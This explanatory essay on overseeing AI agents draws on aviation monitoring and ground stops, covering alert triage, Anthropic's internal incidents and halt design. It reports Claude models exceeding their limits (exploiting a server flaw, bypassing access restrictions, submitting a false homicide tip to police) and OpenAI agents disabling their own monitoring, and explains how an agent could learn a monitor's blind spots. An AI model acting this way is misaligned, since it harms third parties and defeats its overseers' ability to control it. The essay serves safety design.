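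Suppose one in 10,000 responses is a case that a monitor should flag, and the monitor catches 99% of these cases but wrongly flags 1% of all other responses. In a million responses, it would raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. A person spending two minutes on each alert would need more than eight working weeks to review them all. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% for about half the alerts to be correct.

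Developers therefore also use AI to sort the alerts. When Anthropic looked for more break-ins, it scanned about 481 million records of model activity. A first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per record, a person would have needed about 77 years of full-time work to review the flagged records. An earlier scan of 141,000 records had missed the fourth incident because the AI search that collected them had left some out. Even a thorough review can give false reassurance if relevant records are missing.

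People can struggle with oversight even without time pressure. AI models train in software environments that set tasks and give rewards, and a badly designed environment can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic used automated checks to find flawed environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one flagged. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic says reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have, but it does not say how often this happened. In April, it froze changes to the environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

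Supervising several agents at once is difficult in a way that the fan-out formula for drones obscures, because an agent that works alone for longer may also take longer to check. A supervisor can see a drone's current state on a map, however long it has been flying alone. To understand an agent's state, the supervisor may have to review everything it has done since the last check. If this takes a tenth of the time the agent spent working, one person can supervise at most 11 agents. Letting agents work alone for longer would not raise that limit, because the supervisor would have more to review. Better summaries would raise it, but the supervisor would then depend on whoever or whatever writes them.

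*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents suggest changes and people reserve their effort for decisions, which are much rarer than changes. This would make the workload manageable if someone can reliably tell which changes involve a decision, but some consequential actions look routine.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models taking actions on real websites that the company had not intended. The models filled in a web form, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on their web tool. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access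 in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic does not say how many cases there were.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

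A monitor that checked only this list might have found nothing wrong, just as it might miss a wrong delivery address in a flight plan. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the dates are more than eleven weeks apart. Anthropic had begun reviewing its records in July, but it looked at hacking tests first and less serious behaviour later. That order was sensible, but it meant that the police had a false lead in their files and had not been told it was false.

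### Switching off the internet as a ground stop

Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like a ground stop, the suspension applies to every run, including the great majority that would have gone well, so nobody has to know which run will go wrong next. Evaluations that do not need the internet can continue, much as medical flights did in November 2026.

The FAA stopped departures within half an hour of the first trouble, while aircraft were still at risk, but Anthropic's suspension came months after the false tip and could only prevent new cases. The company had acted faster but more narrowly in the summer, when it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. A general suspension on 30 July, when it disclosed the first break-ins, would have been too late to stop the false tip but would have prevented similar actions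 in internal evaluations over the next ten weeks. It would also have meant ten weeks without tests that need the live web.

The FAA has the authority to ground every airline in the country, while Anthropic's suspension covers only its own internal evaluations, and Anthropic decides when to lift it. Rijo reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its new monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. A stronger test would use cases that the monitor's developers had not seen, preferably chosen by outsiders. METR, which evaluates AI systems, is independently investigating the four break-ins and can examine records from outside the period when they happened.

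### When an agent acts against its monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

An AI agent may be able to read its monitor's code, learn what the monitor flags, or find another way to do the same thing. Aviation offers little guidance on this problem, because drones fail from wind, worn parts and software mistakes, none of which adapts to the monitor. Attackers can fake satellite signals, but they are outside the system, and the drone has no part in the deception.

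A monitor's detection rate means much less when agents can learn what it misses. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad actions in a test and misses only those that an agent splits across several files. The rate holds if agents misbehave at random, but the monitor will never catch an agent that has learned to split its bad actions. That agent's record will look the same as a well-behaved agent's.

Adjusting a drone until it raises fewer conformance alerts probably makes it fly closer to its plan, but training an AI model until it raises fewer alerts may make it either behave better or get better at avoiding detection. When Anthropic added a live monitor to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding evasion. Anthropic also tries not to train models on their written reasoning, in case they learn to hide it, but found that it had accidentally trained on this reasoning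 in some runs.

The evidence so far does not suggest that agents routinely plot against their overseers. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight in its four incidents, which it attributed to biased reasoning and a reckless determination to finish the task. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, whereas a drone's position reports do not depend on who reads them.

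Some protections work whatever the agent's motives. The monitor should run on systems the agent has no permission to change, and the agent should stop automatically if monitoring is lost. Neither protection helps when the monitor does not recognize an action as harmful, so developers also have to limit what an agent can do before anyone notices.

### What counts as a safe state

A drone can fall when it stops, but the danger in stopping an AI agent is what it leaves behind, such as a payment it has sent but not recorded, or a customer database half moved to a new system. Stopping Mythos 5 after the upload would not have removed its package from the machines that had installed it. A safe state for an agent therefore has to include everything the agent has changed, and people have to plan for it before the task begins.

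The best protection is to make actions reversible. An agent can prepare a payment or a new version of a website and hold it until a person or another program approves it. Emails and published software are hard to take back, so they should be checked before release. A database change can run as a single transaction, so that either every part takes effect or none does.

Limited permissions cap the damage from the remaining actions. The possible loss before a halt is:

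loss = actions per minute × minutes until the halt × largest loss per action

An agent that issues 20 refunds a minute, each up to $50, could lose $30,000 in the half hour it takes someone to notice and respond. If its account allows only $2,000 of refunds without approval, it has to stop after 40 refunds of $50, which takes two minutes, even if nobody is watching. Permissions should also expire when the agent stops, so that a password nobody remembered to revoke can't be used after the task ends.

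A checkpoint is a saved state that people can return to. Anthropic says that in February 2026 it noticed Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training, discarded three days of training, and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. An agent's task can have checkpoints too, but restoring the agent's files does not undo what it has sent to others. The saved information may also be out of date, so the agent should check current prices, files and other agents' plans before resuming, just as a drone that has strayed from its plan needs a new check before the plan becomes active again.

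Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. In one of the four break-ins, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before assigning it, because agents often look for other methods when the intended one is blocked. A "stop and report" command that is always available would be simple to add, provided that training does not punish agents for using it.

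A halt may have to cover more than one agent. In the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, four runs of the same test attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the fictional target. Stopping one run would have left the others with the same instructions and misunderstanding. Pausing every copy after an unexplained failure is safer, as it is with identical drones.

Anyone affected should be able to request a halt, and a monitor should be able to order one automatically. The decision to restart should belong to a named person who can see what the agent changed and is accountable for the decision, not to the agent or an employee whose only concern is a deadline. After its freeze in April, Anthropic required a new certification of every repaired training environment before its next use. The equivalent for an agent would be to show that its unfinished actions have been completed or reversed,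 that the cause of the problem has been removed, and that the monitor now stops the same behaviour.
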